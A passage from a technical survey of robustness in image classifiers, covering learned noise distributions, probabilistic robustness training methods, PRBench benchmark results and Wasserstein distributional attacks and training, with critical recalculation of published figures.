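Every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ must stay within the budget. The measure is at most the robustness under any single distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ and at least the worst-case robustness. It equals worst-case robustness if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution within the budget, including those that put all their probability on one point, so any difference between the two is due to the distributions the tester leaves out.

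In practice, the method uses a mixture of Gaussian bell curves in a space much smaller than the image:

1. A small network takes the classifier's internal features for an image, and in some versions its true label. It outputs the centre, spread and weight of each bell curve.
2. The method draws a change from this mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and squeezes it into the budget.
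3. Training adjusts the small network to lower the right label's lead over its strongest rival. The classifier itself stays fixed.
4. The tester then draws changes for new images, with no further adjustment, and counts how often the classifier is still right.

The next table gives results for ordinary networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget on CIFAR-10. Each figure is accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy. The motion blur is at the mildest level of a standard corruption test and is not restricted to the budget.

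| Dataset and network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | Motion blur | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 33.8 | 0.0 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 failed on 0.7% of tries under uniform noise and 9% under learned noise, a 13-fold difference. Learned noise was also more informative about adversarially trained networks, which all scored close to 100% under fixed noise. An adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 scored 99.8% under uniform noise, 95.6% under learned noise and 89.3% under motion blur.

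The learned score is pessimistic compared with fixed noise, but not a safe lower limit for real disturbances. Mild motion blur did more damage than learned noise to 7 of the 12 ordinary networks and to all 9 adversarially trained ones. Blur can change pixels by more than the budget allows, so these results don't contradict the theory, but they show that a user who knows only that the noise is "unknown" cannot rely on the score.

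The search also does not find the worst distribution in its set. The distributions that may depend on the image include all those that do not, so their worst case must be at least as harmful. In the experiments, however, noise that could depend on the image was often less harmful. With seven bell curves and a budget of 16/255, the ResNet18 scored 84.2% when the noise could depend on the image and 73.3% when it could not. These figures do not match the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores.

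Other settings changed the score even more. With noise that depended only on the label, the score fell from 64.9% to 36.9% when the method could change pixels directly instead of enlarging a smaller pattern. In a test on a small set of images, it fell from 50% to 25% as the number of bell curves increased from one to three and the number of training passes from 100 to 500. The reported score is therefore an upper limit that a better search can lower, like robust accuracy under an attack.

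The learned noise also takes more computing time than it first appears to. The slides for *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* describe AutoAttack as 7 to 30 times slower, and on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 AutoAttack took 30 seconds while the learned noise took 4. But fitting the noise took 50 passes of 69 seconds each, or nearly an hour. AutoAttack is also unusually quick on ordinary networks, because most images fail early.

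With fewer restrictions, the score moves towards the worst case that the measure was meant to avoid, so a better search does not solve the main difficulty. The method learns from images and the classifier's mistakes, not from recordings of real noise. To give the score a practical meaning, testers would have to limit the set to distributions that resemble disturbances measured in use.

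## Training trials for probabilistic robustness

Developers can also train a network to lower its failure probability under noise, using random noise, the worst part of that noise, the centre of the widest region of errors, or samples from an adversarial distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three approaches with adversarial training in the PRBench benchmark. It concluded that developers may have little practical need for separate methods, because adversarial training already makes networks robust to noise. That conclusion depends on how the benchmark treats images that a network misclassifies without any noise.

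### Training on random noise

Noise augmentation adds a new random change to each training image and keeps the original label. It replaces the worst-case loss of adversarial training with an average over a fixed noise distribution $\omega$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big].$$

In each training step, the developer adds one randomly drawn change to each image and updates the weights on the noisy image as usual. This adds almost no computation. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trace the technique to 1992 and note that it leaves networks too sensitive to small deliberate changes. They wanted a method between training for average performance over random changes and training for the worst case.

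### Training on the worst part of the noise

Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training loses accuracy mainly by guarding against a few rare changes. They set a tolerance $\rho$ for each image's failure probability. For a general loss, they replace the maximum loss with the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the changes.

Suppose there are 20 equally likely changes. Eighteen have a loss of 0.3, one has a loss of 1.0 and one has a loss of 2.0. With $\rho = 0.1$, the level is 0.3, because only two of the 20 changes exceed it. This level is hard to minimise by gradient descent, since slightly lowering the two largest losses does not move it. The method therefore minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the changes:

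$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\; \Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\max(J(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\;0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, CVaR is 1.5, because a threshold $\alpha$ of 1.0 gives $1.0 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.5$ and no other threshold gives less. Training draws 20 noisy copies of each image, adjusts the threshold, and updates the weights using only the copies whose loss is above it. CVaR is never lower than the level that Robey and colleagues wanted to reduce, so a low CVaR guarantees that this level is low too. But the method concentrates on the changes that the tolerance was supposed to exclude.

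A tolerance of 1 gives noise augmentation, and a tolerance near zero gives the worst case. Robey and colleagues preferred this to an earlier compromise, the soft maximum

$$\frac1t \log \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[e^{\,tJ(\theta,x+\delta,y)}\big],$$

because its gradient becomes unstable when $t$ is large and the value of $t$ has no clear meaning for robustness.

They also proved two results that Robey (2025) repeats in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. In the high-dimensional settings they studied, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on clean data as the best possible classifier. Learning such a classifier takes no more training examples than ordinary learning, whereas learning one that resists worst-case attacks can take arbitrarily many. These results describe ideal solutions, so they do not show how well a network trained on 20 noisy copies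 per image will perform.

The linear cat classifier suggests that such a network will stay close to the average case. The worst 5% of uniform noise within 8/255 lowers the classifier's score by only 0.037 on average, while an attacker with the same limit lowers it by 1.74.

### AT-PR: the widest region of errors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, kept the attack but changed which adversarial example it selects. PGD climbs towards the highest loss, which may lie in a narrow pocket that noise almost never hits. Their method, AT-PR, looks for the point with the most room around it in which every image is an error:

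$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $k(x+\delta)$ is the radius of the largest ball around the altered image that contains only errors. For each training image, the method works like this:

1. Run PGD from several random starting points to collect adversarial examples on different peaks of the loss.
2. From each one, follow the gradient to the nearest decision boundary and record the distance.
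3. Keep the example with the largest distance.
4. Train on that example with the original label.

Suppose PGD finds two adversarial examples. One has a loss of 5 and lies 0.01 from the decision boundary, and the other has a loss of 2 and lies 0.3 from it. Standard adversarial training would train on the first, while AT-PR would train on the second.

Radius is a sensible guide to volume in high dimensions. With 3,072 pixel values, a ball with a 10% larger radius has about $10^{127}$ times the volume. But the method can only choose among regions that PGD has found. If each start has a 10% chance of reaching a region, five starts will all miss it 59% of the time.

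Ford and colleagues found that the boundary near many images is almost flat. Where it is, the point deepest inside the error region is also likely to have a very high loss, so AT-PR and PGD would choose similar examples. Zhang and colleagues reported from experiments with 38 networks that AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than worst-case training did, but the later results below show a much smaller difference.

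### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, starts from two distributions over altered images $x'$:

$$p_{\text{dis}}(x') \propto e^{-c_1\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2}, \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x') \propto e^{\,c_2 J(\theta,x',y)} .$$

The "distance" distribution assigns higher probability to images close to the original, and the "victim" distribution assigns higher probability to images with a high loss. Multiplying the two gives an adversarial distribution, which favours images that are both close and misclassified. Training is meant to push the distance and victim distributions apart, so that fewer images are likely under both.

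The paper measures this separation with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness from it. Most terms in the bound cancel, leaving

$$\Pr_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[f(x')\neq y\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[J(\theta,x',y)\big]}{J_{\min}},$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest loss of any misread image. This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be large when its average is small. A network that misreads an image gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so $J_{\min}$ is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, noise therefore causes errors at most about 10% of the time.

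To improve the bound, a developer has to lower the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is noise augmentation again. The new method differs in how it estimates that average. It draws adversarial images and then gives those with a high loss less weight, to correct for drawing them too often. In practice, each training step has four parts:

1. Start from an image of random static for each training image.
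2. For 100 steps, add a little noise, then follow the gradient towards a smaller distance from the original and a higher loss.
3. Give each image in the batch a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta J}$.
4. Update the network on the weighted loss.

The derivation gives $\beta = c_2 = 0.42$ when all the samples come from one image. In a batch of different images, that value would put nearly all the weight on the easiest ones, so the experiments use $\beta = 0.001$. The method is supposed to down-weight extreme examples, but at this setting an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. An appendix shows that with this $\beta$, perfect sampling and very large batches, the method minimises almost exactly the soft maximum that Robey and colleagues had rejected, with $t = 0.419$.

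A calculation from the published settings shows that the sampling is far from accurate. With $c_1 = 0.3$, the distance distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.3 per pixel before clipping, which exceeds the range of pixel values, so true samples would look like static. A correct sampler with these settings would add noise of about 0.77 per pixel at each step, but the method adds 0.001. It therefore behaves almost like a deterministic attack with a penalty on size, close to the attack Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

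For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method scored 95.5% under noise of radius 0.1, compared with 95.3% for PGD training. At radius 0.2 it scored 80.6%, compared with 77.0%. Under a PGD attack, however, its accuracy was only 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. PGD training limited perturbations to 8/255, while the new method only penalises their distance, so some of the difference may come from the size of the perturbations used in training.

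The weights probably contributed little. Without them, the score at radius 0.2 was 79.8%. On CIFAR-100, they appeared to add 3 points for a larger network and nothing for the ResNet-18. When the researchers added the weights to FGSM training of the larger network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 42.6%. A 1% change in weights is unlikely to have caused that rise directly. The run without the weights may have suffered catastrophic overfitting while the run with them did not. The comparison also leaves out noise augmentation, the method the bound itself supports.

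### What PRBench measured

Zhang and colleagues trained 222 networks with ten architectures on seven datasets. The table shows their main results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give, at two radii, the average share of uniform random changes that leave the answer correct. KL-PGD finds attacks as TRADES does but trains on them with the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD attack (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Noise 0.03 (%) | Noise 0.12 (%) | Seconds per epoch |
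|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 33.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 46.53 | 47.39 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 53.15 | 50.84 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 25 |
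| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 48.43 | 47.06 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 27 |

Networks trained against attacks did best under noise, although they weren't trained on it. Zhang and colleagues call this probabilistic robustness "for free". The linear cat classifier shows why. Uniform noise of radius 0.12 typically moves its score by 0.07, while the attacker moves it by 1.74, so a margin large enough to survive the attack is also large enough to survive much bigger noise. The reverse doesn't hold, and networks trained on noise had almost no robustness to attacks.

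CVaR training took about 20 times as long per epoch as noise augmentation and did slightly worse under noise. The resulting network has no measurable worst-case robustness, since the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero. PGD left accuracy at 33.45% within the same budget, probably because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was a poor guide to adversarial examples. Carlini-Wagner uses the gap between scores instead of that loss.

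Small differences in score between the adversarially trained networks mean little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the learned noise distributions described earlier, conclude that scores under fixed noise saturate after adversarial training. Even so, 99.63% is low by engineering standards, because at that rate noise would cause an error about every nine seconds in the earlier camera example.

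### Counting images misread without noise

PRBench computes the noise scores only over images that a network classifies correctly without noise. The test images therefore differ between networks, and a network that misclassifies difficult images can look more robust because its score excludes them.

For example, suppose a test has 90 easy images and 10 hard ones, and noise never affects how either of two networks reads the easy ones. The first network reads all 100 images correctly without noise, but noise makes it misread the hard ones half the time. The second always misreads the hard ones. The first scores 95% on this measure and the second scores 100%, although the second does no better on any image.

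Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. This share slightly understates total accuracy under noise because it leaves out images that the network gets right only with noise. The next table contains calculations from the published figures, not results that Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Training | Radius 0.03 (%) | Radius 0.08 (%) | Radius 0.10 (%) | Radius 0.12 (%) |
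|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| CVaR | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |

Ordinary training is 9 points ahead of PGD training at radius 0.03 but 35 points behind at 0.12. Training on Gaussian noise does better than PGD training at the three smaller radii and about equally well at the largest. Its clean accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than that of ordinary training. If the test noise is also Gaussian, PGD training moves ahead at radius 0.10.

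The original score measures only how likely noise is to change a network's answer on an image it already classifies correctly. This suits an operator who has already checked the clean answers, such as a factory with a fixed set of parts to recognise. Someone choosing a network for new images needs the combined figure, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not noise caused it. Neither figure covers deliberate attacks. AutoAttack accuracy does, but it counts all test images, so PGD training's 46.34% under AutoAttack is not directly comparable with its 99.63% on the original score. Of the images that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies about 55% correctly under AutoAttack.

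Zhang and colleagues chose their scoring deliberately. They report that Robey and colleagues' code included misread images, and object that a network that is stably wrong is not robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the true label, so a stably misread image counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also cite another paper's rule that a misread image should have zero robustness, which is a reason to keep it in the total.

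This choice affects the main claim for CVaR. Robey and colleagues reported that it beat every other method by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 when a model had to classify each image correctly under at least 99% of random changes. Multiplying PRBench's figures for that requirement by clean accuracy gives 83.2% for CVaR, 82.2% for PGD, 85.2% for ordinary training and 89.4% for uniform noise. These figures are rough because PRBench tries only 100 random changes per image, so an image that fails 2% of the time would still pass about 40% of such tests.

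### Generalisation to new images

Zhang and colleagues also compared each network's scores on training and test images. Under noise of radius 0.03, the gap between the two was 11.4 points for PGD training and 11.7 for AT-PR, but only 4.8 for uniform noise and 3.9 for CVaR. They conclude that training on noise generalises better than training on attacks.

The published gaps between training and test images cannot come from the noise scores in the main table, because the PGD network scored 99.63% on test images and so could score at most 0.37 points higher on training images. The gaps make sense if they also count images the network misclassifies without noise. The PGD network's accuracy under noise would then fall from about 94.9% on training images to 83.5% on test images. Most of that gap would be a loss of clean accuracy on new images, since noise of this size rarely changes a correct answer.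 A small gap may also mean that a network does badly on both sets. With ordinary training, the gap shrank from 6.2 points at radius 0.03 to 2.5 at radius 0.12 as accuracy collapsed.

Robust overfitting seems to be a smaller problem under noise than under attack. The same PGD network had a gap of 25.0 points under a PGD attack, more than twice its gap under noise. Adversarial training can generalise better than this. In one test, adding a data-filtering step to TRADES reduced its gap under noise from 9.6 to 4.6 points and its time per epoch from 25 to 16 seconds, with almost no loss of accuracy.

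Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to a lack of smoothness. When the weights change slightly, the worst point near an image can jump somewhere else, so the training gradient jumps too. This adds a term to their upper bound on the gap. An average over fixed noise has no such jump. They state that CVaR doesn't either, but that can't be true for every smooth loss. If the loss is $\theta\delta$ and $\delta$ is uniform between −1 and 1, CVaR, the average over the worst share $\rho$, is $(1-\rho)|\theta|$, and its gradient jumps at $\theta = 0$.

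### The case for separate methods

Zhang and colleagues call their conclusion a "bold hypothesis" that others should test. They recommend more work on versatile adversarial training, including AT-PR and KL-PGD. The evidence favours KL-PGD, which does slightly better than AT-PR at every radius in the combined table and takes about a sixth of the time to train.

The hypothesis fits some datasets much better than others. The next table repeats the multiplication at radius 0.12 for ResNet-18 networks. CINIC-10 mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-50 contains 50 of the ImageNet classes at full size.

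| Dataset | Ordinary (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.9 | 44.4 | 51.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 1.1 | 44.0 | 60.8 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet-50 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 58.8 |

PGD training is clearly ahead on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. It is behind noise training on SVHN and both ImageNet subsets, and behind ordinary training on SVHN and ImageNet-50. At radius 0.03, noise training beats PGD training on all six datasets, by 6 to 15 points.

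Adversarial training also helps pretrained networks less. For a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the same calculation at radius 0.12 gives 86.7% for ordinary training, 89.1% for uniform noise and 85.6% for PGD training. PGD training took 950 seconds per epoch, compared with 82 for each of the other two.

A developer who needs protection from attackers should therefore train against attacks, and will usually get robustness to noise as well. For noise alone, neither CVaR nor probabilistic adversarial training has shown a clear advantage over plain noise augmentation. PRBench may understate the benefit of noise augmentation, because the networks were trained on noise of at most 8/255, or 0.031, and the test at 0.12 used noise almost four times as large. A developer who expected noise of that size would train on it, but PRBench includes no such trial.

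## Attacks on the whole data distribution

The probabilistic and pointwise measures apply to each image separately. Distributionally robust optimisation instead trains a model to do well on every data distribution close to the original one. The worst of these distributions might come from an attacker who alters many images at once, or from the difference between a finite training set and the inputs the model receives in use.

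### Wasserstein balls

Let $P$ be the distribution of labelled images. A transport plan turns $P$ into another distribution $Q$ by stating how much probability moves from each image $x$ to each altered image $x'$. Labels have to stay the same. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \min_{\text{plans}} \Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

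The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ within that distance of $P$, and $V(\rho)$ is the worst-case expected loss over the ball.

With order 1, the radius limits the average distance that images move. With order 2, it limits the root-mean-square distance, so one large move counts for more than several small ones with the same total. As the order $p$ grows, the largest move dominates the average, and the distance of infinite order is the largest distance that any image has to move. Limiting that distance to $\rho$ lets each image move by up to $\rho$ regardless of the others, which is the pointwise attack. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) lists several proofs of this equivalence, the earliest from 2017.

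### Four images and a shared budget

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies four images that lie 0.5, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0 from its decision boundary. An attacker with a pointwise budget of 1, who can move each image by at most 1, can cause only the first to be misclassified.

A mean-square budget of 1 allows the four squared distances to add up to 4. Moving the first three images to the boundary uses 0.25 + 1.44 + 1.69 = 3.38, so the attacker can change all three answers. Moving the fourth would take 9 by itself.

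The attacker can still use the remaining 0.62, because a distribution may contain two versions of the same image. Moving 6.9% of the fourth image's probability uses exactly that amount. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which the attacker first causes the errors that require the smallest changes and then part of the next one.

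| Test with a budget of 1 | Accuracy on the four images (%) |
|---|---|
| Random change of length up to 1 | almost 100 |
| Worst change to each image | 75.0 |
| Worst distribution, order 2 | 23.3 |
| Worst distribution, order 1 | 16.7 |

The first row assumes flat boundaries and 3,072 pixel values. The ranking in the table holds for any classifier if the images, norm and budget are the same and the noise stays within the budget. Random noise ranks below the worst change because it can't do more harm. Any attack that moves each image by at most $\rho$ also keeps the average movement within $\rho$, so the Wasserstein ball contains the resulting distribution. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) state the same inequality for losses in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

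Distributional robustness is therefore stricter than pointwise robustness, and probabilistic robustness is more lenient, but this need not hold when the budgets differ. For example, with a radius of 0.2, the order-2 attacker could cause errors on only 64% of the first image's probability. Accuracy would then be 84%, higher than under the pointwise attack with a budget of 1.

### Putting a price on distance

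Nobody can search all the distributions in a Wasserstein ball directly. Sinha and colleagues used a duality theorem that replaces this search with a separate problem for each image. For order 2 it gives

$$V(\rho) = \min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big(J(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. The attacker moves an image only if the extra loss exceeds the penalty, and because $\gamma$ is the same for all images, the attacker uses the budget where it raises the loss most.

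In the four-image example, with a loss of 1 for each error, the best penalty rate is 1/9. The penalty for causing an error is then only 0.03 on the first image, but 1 on the fourth, which equals the loss the error adds. The formula gives an average loss of 0.111 + 0.656 = 0.767, which matches the accuracy of 23.3% in the table.

Finding the right price for a chosen radius would be slow during training, so Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ and accept whatever radius results. Each training step has three parts:

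1. Start from a training image.
2. Take 15 gradient steps that raise the loss minus the price of the distance moved.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss at the point reached, with the original label.

PGD may stop at a local maximum below the highest one, but the penalty can prevent this. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss gradient changes as the image changes. If $\gamma$ is larger than $L$, the penalty curves downwards more sharply than the loss can curve upwards, so the penalised loss has only one maximum, and gradient steps find it.

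This guarantee requires a large penalty on changes to the data, which allows only small changes. It also requires a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues used ELU, a smoother activation function than ReLU.

### The certificate and its limits

The expression inside the braces is an upper bound on $V(\rho)$ for every $\gamma$, so a tester can choose any $\gamma$, find the maximum for each test image and compute the bound. No distribution within $\rho$ of the test set can have a higher average loss than this bound. Dividing the bound by $\log 2$ gives an upper limit on the share of errors, as in the bound for probabilistic adversarial training, so a certified loss of 0.14 allows errors on at most about 20% of the images.

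Extending this from a sample to the population adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training images. Sinha and colleagues concede that the resulting bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the certificate omit the error term.

They tested the method on MNIST with a penalty at which 98% of training images had a single peak, so even here the theory didn't cover every image. The network was at least 99% accurate on clean images. It resisted small attacks at least as well as networks trained with FGSM or PGD, but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

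A certificate for the loss can also favour the less accurate model. Suppose a classifier with ten labels always gives the right label a probability slightly above 10% and the others slightly less, even under attack. It never makes an error, but its cross-entropy loss is about 2.3. Another classifier always gives the right label 49.9% and one wrong label 50.1%, so it is always wrong, but its loss is about 0.7. Le and colleagues proved that this reversal can occur for cross-entropy and several other common losses, at every order and positive radius. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking by loss is the reverse of their ranking by error.

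The penalty remains a common way to train for distributional robustness. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two new methods for this setting and tests them on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

### The first-order method

A fixed price is the right one for some radius, but not necessarily for the radius a tester cares about. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, keep the radius and approximate the loss instead. For a small radius and an order above 1,

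$$V(\rho) \approx V(0) + \rho S, \qquad S = \Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\rVert_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The starred norm measures the steepness of the loss. It is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when the attacker's changes are measured in $\ell_\infty$, and the gradient's Euclidean length when they are measured in $\ell_2$. The sensitivity $S$ is the average steepness for a pointwise attack and the root-mean-square steepness for order 2.

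If the loss has steepness 1 at one image and 3 at another, a pointwise attacker with radius 0.1 moves both images by 0.1 and raises the average loss by 0.2. The order-2 attacker with the same radius moves each image in proportion to the steepness there, by 0.045 and 0.134, and raises the average loss by 0.224.

Bai and colleagues turn this into an attack by taking many small steps of this kind. After each step, they measure the root-mean-square change over the whole test set and scale the changes back if it exceeds the radius. With infinite order, all images move at the same rate and the attack becomes PGD.

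The choice of loss matters more in a distributional attack than in a pointwise one, because the images share a perturbation budget, and any budget used on an image the model already misclassifies is unavailable for the others. Cross-entropy and the logit-ratio loss (DLR) both keep perturbing such images. Bai and colleagues rectified DLR by setting it to zero once the model misclassifies an image, so the gradient vanishes and the image uses no more of the budget.

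### Results on RobustBench models

The next table gives the average accuracy Bai and colleagues measured for leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. AutoAttack is pointwise, and the other three columns are order-2 attacks that differ only in their loss.

| Norm and budget | AutoAttack (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | DLR (%) | Rectified DLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
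| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

The true distributional accuracy can't be higher than the pointwise accuracy, so the 79.00% figure shows only that the DLR attack used its budget inefficiently. With the rectified loss, accuracy is lower than under AutoAttack, by 12 points for $\ell_\infty$ and 14 points for $\ell_2$.

Networks with similar accuracy under AutoAttack can also differ under the distributional attack. Two large networks from Gowal's group have pointwise accuracies of 65.9% and 66.1%. The order-2 attack reduces accuracy to 50.6% for the first, which was trained with extra photographs, and to 59.3% for the second, which was trained with 100 million generated images. Both order-2 figures are upper bounds, so a stronger attack could narrow or reverse the gap.

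Bai and colleagues also derived a quick estimate of how much accuracy survives. Let $A(\rho)$ be accuracy under attack and $M$ the average loss on images that the model misreads without an attack. For small $\rho$, and if few images lie near the decision boundary,

$$\frac{A(\rho)}{A(0)} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{M - V(\rho)}{M - V(0)} .$$

If $M$ is 1.5 and an attack raises the average loss from 0.3 to 0.6, the model keeps at least about 75% of its clean accuracy. For 100 images and a ResNet-18, computing the estimate took half a second, compared with nearly three minutes for AutoAttack. But at the usual budget of 8/255, the estimate was higher than the accuracy AutoAttack measured for some networks, so it is not a certificate.

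### A stronger distributional attack

Bai and colleagues' attack moves all of an image's probability to one altered version, and it may spend budget on an image without ever causing an error. Le and colleagues separate finding errors from paying for them:

1. For each correctly classified image, step towards its strongest rival labels until the answer changes.
2. Repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first error, to find an error close to the boundary.
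3. Spend the shared budget on the errors found, with a linear program that chooses how much probability to move to each.

The table compares accuracy for one ResNet-18 per dataset, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across all the search methods tested.

| Dataset | Clean (%) | Pointwise, AutoAttack (%) | Order 2, Bai and colleagues (%) | Order 2, Le and colleagues (%) | Order 1, best attack (%) |
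|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 14.5 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | 52.9 | 25.3 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowers order-2 accuracy by another 21.5 points. Most of the reduction comes from better use of the budget. Keeping the older attack's search but adding larger changes, the halving step and the linear program lowers accuracy to 31.4%. The average of 45.46% reported in 2023 is therefore probably far too high.

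With the usual budgets, two of the three networks have zero accuracy at order 1, so comparing such networks would require a smaller radius.

### Fine-tuning for distributional robustness

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted TRADES by replacing its pointwise attack with an order-2 Wasserstein distributional attack. They compute the attack with the rectified loss but update the weights with cross-entropy, because the rectified loss has no gradient on misclassified images, which training has to correct.

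A shared budget is awkward for training, which processes a few hundred images at a time, because an exact attack would recompute the sensitivity $S$ over the whole training set after every update. Bai and colleagues instead estimate $S$ from a random tenth of the images and give each batch a budget in proportion to its own sensitivity.

They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for up to 20 epochs, using only original CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

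| Network | Extra data in first training | Clean (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | Order-2 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | none | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal's group, 2020 | photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui's group, 2023 | 20 million generated | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
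| Zekai Wang's group, 2023 | 20 million generated | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Distributional accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points for all five networks. Pointwise robustness fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three networks that had used extra data, although the paper's abstract describes it as maintained. The 2020 network lost more in each of the other two columns than it gained in distributional accuracy.

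The gains are uncertain. They were measured against the original networks, which had no further training, so some of the improvement may come from further training of any kind. The test attack was also a 20-step version of the training attack, and Le and colleagues' attack has since proved much stronger.

### Robust overfitting under a Wasserstein limit

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training against a whole distribution hardly helps with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new images as training continues. It might have been expected to generalise better than training against single points. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with each method and tested it against PGD.

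| Training method | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.9 | 45.2 | 7.8 |
| Wasserstein | 53.2 | 46.6 | 6.6 |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 52.0 | 48.6 | 3.4 |

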